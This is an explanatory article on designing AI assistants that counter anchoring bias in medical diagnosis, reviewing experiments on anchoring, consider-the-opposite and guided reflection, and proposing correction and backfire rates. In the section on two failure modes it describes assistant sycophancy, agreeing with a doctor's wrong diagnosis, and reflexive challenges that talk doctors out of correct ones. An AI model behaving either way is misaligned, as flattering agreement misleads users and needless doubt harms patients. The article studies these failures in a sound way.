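# Designing AI assistants that counter anchoring without becoming reflexively contrarian

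## Anchoring in diagnosis and the two ways an assistant can fail

Anchoring occurs when an early piece of information influences a later judgement more than it justifies. That information can be an asking price, a colleague's guess or a few words in a patient's notes. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, mostly with numbers, and doctors who write about misdiagnosis often list it among the most common biases in their profession. It now matters to software designers too, because many people make decisions while using an AI assistant, a program usually built on a language model that can comment on a judgement while the person is still forming it. Such an assistant might counter anchoring by asking what else could explain the facts, or by suggesting another explanation. If it does this regardless of the facts, it will also talk people out of correct judgements.

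### From a wheel of fortune to a diagnosis

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then gave their own estimate. The median was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Participants had watched the number come up by chance, so they had no reason to adjust their estimates toward it, and the whole 20-point gap counts as anchoring. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

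People also create their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not nearly enough. A doctor's first impression is closer to this case than to the wheel, because it also comes from unfinished work on the problem.

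Clinicians anchor on numbers much as other people do. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, gave 124 medical providers and trainees scenarios that included a value from an earlier assessment. Participants' judgements tended towards that value, with no significant difference between levels of training.

It is harder to tell whether leaning this way is an error when the number is informative. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI system's prediction shown. The prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier figure did, which the researchers interpret as moderate anchoring. But they also cite the view that it is generally rational to give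 independent, well-meant advice about half the weight. The experts did close to that, and their performance improved with the AI's help.

Diagnosis is even less like the wheel-of-fortune experiment. A diagnosis is a category, so the effect of an anchor on it can't be measured in percentage points, and the early information is nearly always relevant. Medical writers tend to use "anchoring" more loosely, to describe a doctor who keeps to a first diagnosis despite later evidence against it. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) replied to two critics of a hospital study they had helped write. They agreed that earlier research had dealt with numerical anchors and that controlled experiments on anchoring to a diagnosis would be useful.

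### Anchoring, premature closure and confirmation bias

Premature closure and confirmation bias appear alongside anchoring in almost every account of misdiagnosis. Premature closure means ending the search for a diagnosis once one seems to fit. Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence in favour of a belief already held. For example, a doctor may see a breathless man whose notes mention heart failure. She is anchoring if she starts out rating heart failure as more likely than that mention warrants. She shows confirmation bias if she then orders only the test that could support heart failure and explains away a racing pulse that does not fit. Her error is premature closure if she stops thinking about the case as soon as heart failure seems good enough.

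All three can happen with one patient within ten minutes, and one may lead to another. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, found that anchoring was associated with premature closure and delayed correct diagnosis. Its explanation is that a doctor recovers from an anchor by gathering evidence for and against it, and can fail by stopping too soon or by gathering only evidence that supports it.

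Researchers mostly study these errors with vignettes, short written cases in which they can add or remove one detail. Doctors who get a misleading detail usually make the wrong diagnosis more often, a result that fits all three terms. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) discuss an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which a patient's own suggestion of a diagnosis swayed physicians. They accept the effect but dispute its label. Nobody had asked the physicians what they suspected before they saw the suggestion, so it may have shifted an existing judgement or planted a hypothesis that then influenced how they read the rest of the case. Martínez and Martínez propose independently varying whether the cue is neutral ("you are the 47th patient today") or points to a disease, and whether the doctor names a hypothesis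 before or after seeing it. They would also record which tests doctors request, since a run of requests that could only support the favoured diagnosis is direct evidence of confirmation bias.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, used reading speed to look for premature closure. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 cases, some of which contained a conspicuous clue to the wrong disease. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the clue pointed to a return of prostate cancer. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean accuracy was 0.27 without the clue, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the start. Students who met the clue at the start also read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word against 0.49, as one would expect if they had made up their minds. But Al Essa and colleagues concede that confirmation bias could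 produce the same pattern. They had also told the students to work quickly because "the first impression is often correct", which is close to an instruction to close early.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of clue, *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility* (2024), found the opposite effect on time. Its 68 residents, at two Dutch university hospitals, took longer over cases with the distracting clue and felt less confident about them. The researchers called the resulting errors anchoring. Extra time did not explain who resisted the clue, but residents who had shown a week earlier that they knew which findings separate the look-alike diseases were misled by it less often.

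Much of the pull toward the wrong diagnosis in these experiments may not be bias. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on Al Essa and colleagues, points out that the distracting clue is one more clinical fact for the person reading the case, and that it does make the wrong disease more probable. A program that only applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, would also shift toward that disease, but it would not shift further because the clue came first. The order effect is therefore the part that no evidence could justify, and the difference in the students' accuracy between an early and a late clue was not statistically significant.

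Experts also can't reliably identify which bias was at work in a given case. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) had 37 physicians read eight case histories and mark the biases they saw. Agreement on individual biases was close to zero. The physicians reported an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a correct one, so they were largely inferring bias from the outcome.

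The distinction between anchoring and confirmation bias still matters when choosing a remedy. Martínez and Martínez argue that fairly simple measures may be enough for anchoring, such as a pause before the final decision, a different reference point, or a rule that the doctor lists several hypotheses before settling on one. They say confirmation bias often needs slower work, in which the doctor goes through the alternatives systematically and looks for evidence against the favourite. Using the slow procedure on a simple anchoring problem wastes scarce clinic time. If the residents' results are a guide, though, some errors call for neither remedy, and it would be more useful to tell the doctor which finding separates the two diseases. Martínez and Martínez also note that an anchor can help, since a doctor who starts from the true frequency of a disease tends to make better-calibrated estimates.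 They base their matching of remedies to biases on earlier reviews and report no trial of it.

### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in hospital records rather than vignettes. They studied breathless patients with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. Their breathlessness could come from a flare-up of heart failure or from a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the arteries of the lung.

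In the emergency departments of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a triage nurse types a brief reason for the visit, based on what the patient reports, before a doctor sees the patient. The nurse may write only "shortness of breath" or may add the abbreviation for heart failure. Ly and colleagues collected 108,019 visits from 2011 to 2018 by patients aged 30 or over who already had heart failure on record, so the abbreviation added nothing new about their medical history. It appeared in 4,392 visits (4.1%). The researchers excluded patients who were in hospice care, had recently collected blood thinners (which make a clot much less likely) or had an outpatient appointment on the same day.

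They then compared visits to the same doctor with and without the abbreviation, adjusting for age, sex, severity of heart failure, heart rate, oxygen level, earlier clots, recent cancer, recent surgery and other differences. A test for embolism meant a D-dimer blood test, a contrast CT scan of the chest, a lung ventilation scan or an ultrasound of the legs. BNP is a blood test doctors commonly order to check for a flare-up of heart failure.

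| Adjusted outcome | Heart failure in the note | Not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Minutes from arrival to that test | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| Patients given a BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism found in the department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, the doctors tested less for embolism, and when they did test, they took 15.5 minutes longer to do it. They looked harder for heart failure and found fewer embolisms during the visit, although about as many of these patients as of the others turned out to have one within 30 days.

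The argument depends mostly on the similar 30-day rate, which is evidence against an objection like Norman's. If the abbreviation had identified patients at lower risk of a clot, doctors would have been right to test them less. Ly and colleagues found no evidence that it did, and they conclude that the note was associated with delayed diagnosis. This assumes that clots found within the month were already there at the visit. There is also some room for error, because the 95% confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, which is wide relative to a rate of 1.1%.

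The raw counts show a starker difference but rest on few cases. Doctors found 2 of 43 embolisms in the emergency department among patients whose note mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 among the rest. In a commentary, F. Perry Wilson of the Yale School of Medicine calculated that emergency doctors had missed 95% of the clots in the first group and 79% in the second. By Wilson's count, 360 patients in the first group were tested, so about one test in 180 found a clot, compared with one in 60 in the second. This is odd, because if doctors had simply demanded stronger grounds for testing, their tests should have found clots more often. The low rate may well be chance, since only two clots were found. The finding about missed clots rests on the same two patients, whereas the finding about fewer tests rests on thousands of visits.

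Ly and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for their result. The patient may have told both the nurse and the doctor "it's my heart failure again", in which case the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the note. The nurse may have known that the patient came in with flare-ups every few months. Doctors may also have noticed things that were not recorded, such as swelling in both legs or coughing up blood. The two groups differed at the outset. Of the patients with heart failure in the note, 13.7% had a heart rate above 100, against 21.2% of the others, and those with heart failure in the note had been in hospital with the condition more often in the previous year. The result held after adjusting for these differences and in a smaller comparison of matched patients, but neither method can account for unrecorded information. Wilson adds that no one can tell from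 these records whether a doctor never thought of embolism or considered it and judged it unlikely.

The researchers also accept that anchoring probably explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis, and they do not know whether the delay harmed anyone. They studied one clinical problem in one health system, where 97.5% of the patients were men, and accept that their findings may not generalise. Nolan (2023), in *Tom Nolan's research reviews*, thought significant harm unlikely and remarked that less testing for embolism "may not always be such a bad thing".

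They suggest that the nurse could record symptoms and leave out the diagnosis, which would involve no assistant. They also suggest teaching doctors the findings that distinguish one cause of breathlessness from another, which is consistent with what protected the Dutch residents.

### How often the first impression is right

Wilson draws a different lesson, that doctors should always ask "What else could this be?" This is hard to fault as a habit for a junior doctor presenting a case, but whether it suits software depends on how common the alternative diagnosis is. About 1.1% of the patients in the study had an embolism within 30 days, so if an assistant had raised embolism at every visit, roughly 99 in 100 of its warnings would have been about someone who did not have one.

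Limiting the assistant's warnings to visits where the note mentioned heart failure would not have helped much. Even if the warnings had completely cancelled the note's effect, so that doctors found clots at the same rate as in visits where the note didn't mention heart failure, they would have found about 9 of the 43 in the department instead of 2. Finding those seven extra clots would have taken 4,392 interruptions, or more than 600 for each one. That could still be worth it, since a missed clot can be fatal and a question takes seconds to dismiss. But most of the warnings would interrupt doctors who had made no mistake about embolism, and some of those doctors would order a scan to be safe.

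The figure shows only that doctors who passed over embolism were usually right to do so, not that heart failure was the correct diagnosis in the other 99%. Patients can also be breathless from pneumonia or a heart attack, and Wilson suspects that not all of them had a simple flare-up. That the doctors were usually right about embolism is consistent with earlier research on mental shortcuts. In its abstract, *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes these shortcuts, including adjustment from an anchor, as "highly economical and usually effective", but adds that they lead to systematic errors.

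### Agreeing with the wrong, unsettling the right

An assistant helping the emergency doctor can therefore fail in two ways. In the first, the patient has a clot but the doctor has settled on heart failure, and the assistant agrees and gives her more reasons to believe it. Language models are prone to this tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. In the second, the doctor is right that the patient has heart failure, but the assistant keeps bringing up clots until she doubts herself and sends him for a scan he doesn't need. Training an assistant to disagree more often will reduce the first kind of failure, but it will increase the second unless the assistant can tell the two cases apart.

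Measuring this takes two rates. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong first judgements that become right after an intervention. The *backfire rate* is the share of right first judgements that become wrong. Because they are shares of different groups, the difference between them is not meaningful. When most first judgements are right, a low backfire rate can spoil more judgements than a high correction rate repairs, and a break-even formula can show where the two balance. Both rates require someone to record the first judgement before the assistant intervenes. Hospital records like those of Ly and colleagues cannot supply them, because nobody noted what the doctor believed at the start. Neither rate requires deciding which bias caused an error, which is useful because the physicians in Zwaan's study agreed so little about that.

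Research on advice from AI systems uses measures similar to both of these. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements between a person and an AI by who was right at first and whether the person then switched. Someone who starts out right and adopts wrong advice has over-relied on the AI, and someone who starts out wrong and ignores right advice has relied too much on their own judgement. The backfire rate is broader than over-reliance, because an assistant can unsettle a correct judgement without giving wrong advice, just by asking whether the user is sure.

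The few available figures for over-reliance are not large. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering quiz questions in teams with AI systems. The AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. When two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, however, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time. Rosbach and colleagues report that wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time among their pathologists, and they cite 6% to 11% from earlier studies in other medical fields. Their 7% figure may somewhat overstate the AI's influence, because the pathologists made their estimates two weeks apart, and people sometimes change a difficult estimate over that time anyway.

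An assistant *challenges* a user when it questions their judgement or presents an alternative to it. *Reflexive contrarianism* is challenging users about as often when they are right as when they are wrong, and *selective challenge* is challenging them more often when they are wrong. The difference does not depend on how often the assistant challenges users overall. An assistant that objects to only one decision in fifty is still reflexively contrarian if it picks that decision at random.

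To be selective, an assistant needs some evidence about the case that does not come from the user's conclusion. The records that Ly and colleagues used include four of the recognised warning signs for embolism: a fast heart rate, an earlier clot, recent cancer and recent surgery. An assistant that raised embolism only for patients with at least one of these would have stayed silent at at least about 60% of the visits where the note mentioned heart failure, and would have spoken up where a clot was more likely. Nobody has tested that rule on these patients, and it would miss any clot that came without a warning sign. But it would give the doctor a reason along with the question, such as a pulse of 110, which she could check herself.

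## Car experts asked to argue against a suggested price

An assistant with no evidence of its own about a case can still ask users to argue against their own view. In this technique, which psychologists call *consider the opposite*, people give reasons why an initial value or belief may be wrong before making their judgement. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested it on German car mechanics and dealers in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*.

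The experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers) at their workplaces. All were men with more than five years in the trade. He told them his girlfriend had dented the car in a minor collision and he wondered whether the dent was worth fixing on such an old car. He gave them the year and mileage, let them inspect the car and mentioned what he thought it should sell for. He suggested 2,800 marks to half of them and 5,000 to the rest. An independent expert had already valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 (about $2,500 at the time) if bought from one, so each suggested price was 500 marks outside the reasonable range.

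Each expert first said whether the suggested price was too high or too low. Half then gave their own estimate straight away. The experimenter told the others that a friend of his also thought the price too high (or too low, if they had heard 2,800) and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?" They gave their estimates after answering.

| Suggested price | Average estimate, no arguments | Average estimate after arguing against the price | Change |
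|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 | −433 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 | +263 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 | −696 |

Without the question, the customer's guess made a difference of 1,043 marks to the experts' valuations, nearly a third of what a dealer would have paid. This happened even though the experts had the car in front of them and a possible repair job gave them a reason to take the valuation seriously. With the question, the gap shrank by two-thirds. The reduction was statistically significant (p < 0.04) and the remaining gap was only marginally significant, but these figures are rough because each group had only 15 experts.

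### Were the estimates more accurate?

A smaller gap between the groups does not necessarily mean more accurate estimates. With the question, both groups' averages were closer to the 3,300 marks a dealer would have paid. The average for experts who had heard 5,000 went from 263 marks too high to 170 too low, and the average for those who had heard 2,800 went from 780 too low to 517 too low. But the question moved the high group's average further from the 4,500 marks a dealer would have charged, from 937 marks too low to 1,370 too low. The average across both groups hardly changed, from 3,042 marks without the question to 2,957 with it. The question removed much of the customer's influence, but it did not correct the experts' general tendency to value the car below the independent expert's figures.

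The experiment can't provide a correction rate or a backfire rate because each expert gave only one estimate. It also didn't test what happens when experts argue against a correct price, because the researchers deliberately made both suggested prices wrong.

The wording is also a problem because the experts heard that a friend disagreed with the price before they gave any reasons, and that second opinion may have moved their estimates by itself. Mussweiler and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a mechanic might not want to insult a customer by naming a much lower figure until the customer invites criticism. They reply that politeness can't explain why the question also raised the estimates of experts who had heard 2,800 marks, since few customers mind hearing that their car is worth more. They also found that, among the experts who had heard 5,000 marks, those who gave more arguments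 tended to give lower estimates. The correlation was weak (r = −0.39, p < 0.07), and experts who already thought little of the car may have had more to say against it. Neither reply rules out the influence of the friend's opinion, which could have lowered estimates in one group and raised them in the other. An assistant that asks a doctor for evidence against heart failure has the same problem, because she may take the question as a sign that the assistant disagrees.

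### Why warnings and prizes had failed

Mussweiler and colleagues expected the question to work because of their theory of anchoring, the *selective accessibility model*. Suppose someone asks whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. According to the model, people answer by testing whether the price could be 40,000, searching their memory for facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when people make their own estimate, so the estimate comes out too high. The number need not be believable. In an earlier experiment by Strack and Mussweiler, a question about the age of 140 still raised people's estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age.

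If anchoring comes from a one-sided set of facts, a reward for accuracy should not help much, because people will only think harder about the same facts. A warning is hard to act on, because people must judge which way and how far the number has moved their estimates, then adjust by the right amount. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Wilson, Houston, Etling and Brekke (1996) in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the direction of the bias reduced anchoring. People who list reasons against a number only have to bring the missing facts to mind, without working out how far the number has moved their estimates.

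Later replications have also found little benefit from warnings. Röseler and colleagues (2024) ran three with 657 people and found no evidence that a warning changed anchoring, whether the number came from the experimenter or the participants. Psychologists had hoped that warnings would work at least on self-generated anchors, such as a doctor's first impression. FORRT's record of replications for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an earlier paper on these anchors, also lists a failed attempt by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) to confirm that hope. A reminder to doctors to beware of anchoring would be easy to add to an assistant, but these results give little reason to expect it to help much.

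### Arguments that push in either direction

All the arguments in the car experiment opposed the anchor. In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues varied the anchor and the arguments separately. They asked 31 students at the University of Würzburg how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election, and how likely the opposition leader, Oskar Lafontaine, was to become a candidate. Before estimating each probability, the students said whether it was above or below a given figure, 20% for one question and 80% for the other. They had read that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked these figures.

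Before estimating the probabilities, some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. To combine the two questions, the researchers converted each answer into standard deviations above or below the average for that question.

| Anchor | No arguments | Three arguments for | Three arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
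| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |
| Gap | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Arguments for the event raised estimates by about half a standard deviation on average, and arguments against it lowered them by nearly as much, whether or not the arguments opposed the anchor. By contrast, in an earlier American experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues also describe, a reason against the anchor removed its effect, but a reason for it did not.

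In Würzburg, the anchoring effect was smaller among students who had argued against the event, but not significantly so. With about ten students in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Mussweiler and colleagues conclude that the anchor and the arguments have separate effects that add together.

A counterargument is therefore better understood as pushing an estimate in one direction than as freeing it from the anchor. In the car experiment, the gap shrank by 696 marks because the experimenter had aimed the two groups' counterarguments towards each other. Estimates moved down by 433 marks among experts who had heard the high price and up by 263 among those who had heard the low one.

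Opposing an anchor might also overcorrect, replacing one error with another. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event averaged −0.26, while students who saw 20% and argued for it averaged 0.12, so the group with the higher anchor gave the lower estimate. However, the researchers did not test this difference, and these were forecasts with no known right answer.

Whether a push helps depends on where the person starts. Had the customer suggested 3,300 marks, the price a dealer would have paid, an expert who agreed would have had nothing to correct, and a push of a few hundred marks in either direction would have made his estimate worse. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a note that people may "correct for an influence that does not exist" and so distort an accurate judgement.

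People may have some protection against this if they struggle to argue against a value that seems right. The experts who had heard 5,000 marks gave an average of 2.67 arguments against it, while those who had heard 2,800 gave 1.33. The researchers think the lower price seemed more reasonable to the experts, since the average estimate across the whole experiment was 2,999. The low-price group still moved by 263 marks after little more than one argument each. A doctor can often find something that does not quite fit a correct diagnosis, so she may have no trouble arguing against it. Guided reflection, the written procedure for doctors, covers evidence both for and against a diagnosis.

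### Fifty years of anchoring experiments

*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) later tested the same technique in an online survey of 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK. In one scenario, participants set a deadline for answering citizens' emails, and in another they rated an employee's performance. In both, they first saw a number that might influence their answer. Asking them for two reasons why the number was inappropriate reduced anchoring, although an exploratory analysis suggested that the effect depended on context. The paper also cites an earlier attempt to educate people in public service about anchoring, which did not overcome the bias.

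The results were less consistent in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*. Among people with a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered two of four ratings of a supplier by about a third of a standard deviation and had no clear effect on the other two. Participants' stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 73.5% to 68.2%. These changes were significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction.

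*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, covers 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At this size, a typical person who saw the high number would give a higher estimate than about 80% of those who saw the low one. The effect stayed large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, but it varied greatly between studies. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when researchers rewarded accuracy, and when they used a debiasing intervention.

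Comparing studies in this way can mislead, because those that offered rewards may have differed from the rest in other ways. Schley and Weingarten therefore varied such features directly in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Debiasing again reduced anchoring. Rewards had little or no effect, just as the prize offered in 1996 had failed. Anchoring was also stronger when people had to keep something else in mind, which would matter in a busy emergency department. However, Röseler and colleagues' replications had found no such difference.

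Bystranowski and colleagues were more cautious in their 2021 meta-analysis of legal decisions. In a passage quoted by Palo Alto University, they write that debiasing seemed to limit anchoring but the evidence was too scarce to base policy on. They suggest giving judges a relevant number to start from, such as the average damages in similar cases. Martínez and Martínez describe a medical equivalent, using the true frequency of a disease as a helpful anchor.

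The metastudy supports debiasing more than it supports selective accessibility, the theory behind the car experiment. Its results fitted that theory poorly. They were more consistent with the older idea that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, and with accounts that attribute anchoring to noise in people's judgements. Selective accessibility had already been challenged. FORRT's record for *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* lists a failure by Harris and colleagues (2019) to reproduce one of its key results, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, treat selective accessibility as falsified. However, *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) gives the model some support, finding that anchoring effects were specific to particular concepts and persisted over time, as it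 predicts.

The insufficient-adjustment explanation has problems too. If people adjust step by step and stop too soon, hurrying them should strengthen anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 898 people and found no effect of time. In one experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, some with a limit of about two minutes. The limit roughly halved the time they took but did not significantly increase anchoring. It also did not make them feel more hurried, so this was a weak test of pressure. Still, the four experiments give some reason to doubt that pausing before the final decision, one of the simple remedies Martínez and Martínez suggest, would help much on its own.

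*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers another explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one of its seven studies, participants were less likely to move at least six units from the anchor when the maximum was six than when it was fifteen.

Considering the opposite may work even if the selective accessibility explanation is wrong, but the reason it works affects what an assistant should expect when the user is right. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations. People may split the difference between their own view and the opposite one, or they may become less certain when they argue against themselves and shift towards the middle. Either response could move someone away from a correct answer.

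## Guided reflection and bias training for doctors

Arguing against a number pushes an estimate away from it, even when the number is right. Medical researchers have developed a more balanced exercise called *guided reflection*, in which a doctor writes down the evidence for and against her first diagnosis and then does the same for the alternatives. The exercise supplies no medical facts, so an assistant could take a doctor through it without knowing anything about the patient. Medical schools have also tried teaching doctors about cognitive biases and giving them rules for noticing their own, which doesn't require facts about the patient either.

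### The steps of guided reflection

Much of the research comes from Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt at Erasmus University Rotterdam, who call their version deliberate reflection. Mamede and Schmidt, in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, give these steps:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
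4. List the findings that should be there if it were correct but are missing.
5. Name another diagnosis to consider if the first is wrong, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. Do the same for any further alternatives, then rank all the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Step 4 is the least obvious. The notes rarely list what a patient doesn't have, so unless a doctor asks herself what findings the disease would normally produce, she will often miss an absent one.

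Mamede and Schmidt illustrate the procedure with a 48-year-old former smoker who has had three sudden attacks of breathlessness during exertion. A fourth-year medical student worked through his case and produced a table, shortened here. COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease common in smokers.

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but missing | Rank |
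|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, attacks after exercise that pass | First attacks in middle age, no allergies, no family history | Visible effort in breathing, long out-breath | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, chest tightness, smoking | Normal neck veins, clear chest X-ray | Fast breathing, coughing up blood, recent immobility | 2 |
| COPD | Long-term smoking, age, wheezing | Attacks come and go | Phlegm, constant cough | 3 |

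The student thought of pulmonary embolism without a hint, which is what we want from a doctor who has just read "heart failure" in a triage note. But the procedure leaves the student to weigh the findings. A clear X-ray and a missing family history take up one line each, and judging which matters more requires medical knowledge.

The order of the steps may matter too. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment by Ilgen and colleagues in which almost 400 clinicians first listed the three most likely diagnoses and only then wrote down the evidence for and against each. This version did not help. Mamede and Schmidt argue that naming three diagnoses at the start leaves little room for a new idea to emerge from findings that don't fit. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and they accept that researchers still need to compare versions of the instructions.

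Starting with the evidence does not seem to work either. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) describes experiments in which students who listed the relevant features of a case before naming a disease did no better than students who went by resemblance to earlier cases. When the cases were heart tracings, the students who listed features first also noticed more features of the wrong diseases. Students did better if they named a diagnosis first and then checked it against a list of features. An assistant that follows these findings would let the doctor commit to a diagnosis before asking her anything.

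### Hard cases and misleading ones

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, gave 16 written cases to 42 internal medicine residents in northeastern Brazil. Each resident diagnosed some cases by recognising a pattern and others by reflecting. Reflection made no significant difference to accuracy over all the cases, but it improved accuracy on complex, unusual ones. It made no difference on simple cases.

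A later experiment in the same research programme compared residents with medical students. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection raised the residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35% but again did not help on simple ones. Reflection helped the students on simple cases, but on complex cases they did worse when they reflected than when they gave a quick diagnosis.

Mamede and Schmidt explain both results by what the person already knows. In their view, reflection works by bringing out relevant knowledge that a quick diagnosis left unused. A resident facing a routine case has already used the knowledge she needs. If a case is beyond a student's knowledge, she has nothing useful to bring out, and further thought may lead her away from a lucky or half-understood first answer. The same prompt from an assistant could therefore help one user and harm another when both are diagnosing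 the same patient.

Two other experiments came closer to testing anchoring, because the researchers first put a misleading idea in the doctors' minds. They called the effect *availability bias*, overestimating how likely something is because it comes easily to mind. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents in Rotterdam evaluated the diagnoses of six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases looked like earlier ones but involved different diseases. The residents then diagnosed those four again, this time using reflection.

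In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 residents each read the Wikipedia entry for either Legionnaires' disease or Q fever. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Two of the cases resembled the disease they had read about, and they misdiagnosed these as that disease about twice as often as residents who had read the other entry. They then reflected on those two cases.

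| Average score, as a share of the maximum | Quick diagnosis, other cases | Quick diagnosis, misleading cases | Misleading cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents, 2010 | 55% | 39% | 51% |
| First-year residents, 2010 | 36% | 51% | 58% |
| Wikipedia readers, 2014 | 70% | 56% | 71% |

The second-year residents regained most of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost because of the earlier cases, and the Wikipedia readers regained all of theirs. Mamede and Schmidt report similar recoveries in other experiments, where a conspicuous clue or a patient's disruptive behaviour had led doctors to the wrong diagnosis.

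Reflection also improved the diagnoses of the first-year residents, even though the earlier cases had not misled them. They had scored higher on the look-alikes than on the other cases. So some of the benefit probably came from thinking again about a difficult case rather than from undoing a bias. The residents in both experiments also saw each misleading case twice. Mamede and Schmidt mention a separate study in which going through a case again improved diagnoses as much as deliberate reflection did. If that holds up, an assistant could get the same result by asking the doctor to reread the notes, which is far quicker than filling in a table.

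These experiments also provide little evidence about how reflection affects diagnoses that were already correct. The residents reflected only on cases that the researchers had chosen to mislead them, and about half of their first answers were wrong. The emergency doctors who passed over embolism were right to do so about 99 times in 100. A higher average score after reflection means the residents fixed more wrong answers than they introduced on those cases, but it doesn't show how many right answers they changed to wrong ones.

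### Naming the right disease and choosing another

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) counted both kinds of change. They recruited 186 fourth- and fifth-year students during lectures in Dublin and gave each a booklet of four cases based on real patients. The correct diagnoses were appendicitis, an amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

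One group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two groups did the same, then filled in a reflection table that asked for alternatives, two in one group and six in the other, with evidence for and against each. All had an hour for the four cases.

| Group | First impression correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
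| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reflection did not help these students, and the study can't establish that it harmed them.

The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. By a rough calculation, they corrected one in seven of their wrong first diagnoses and abandoned one in five of their right ones. A split of 30 to 40 could easily be chance, but a useful exercise should have produced clearly more corrections than new errors.

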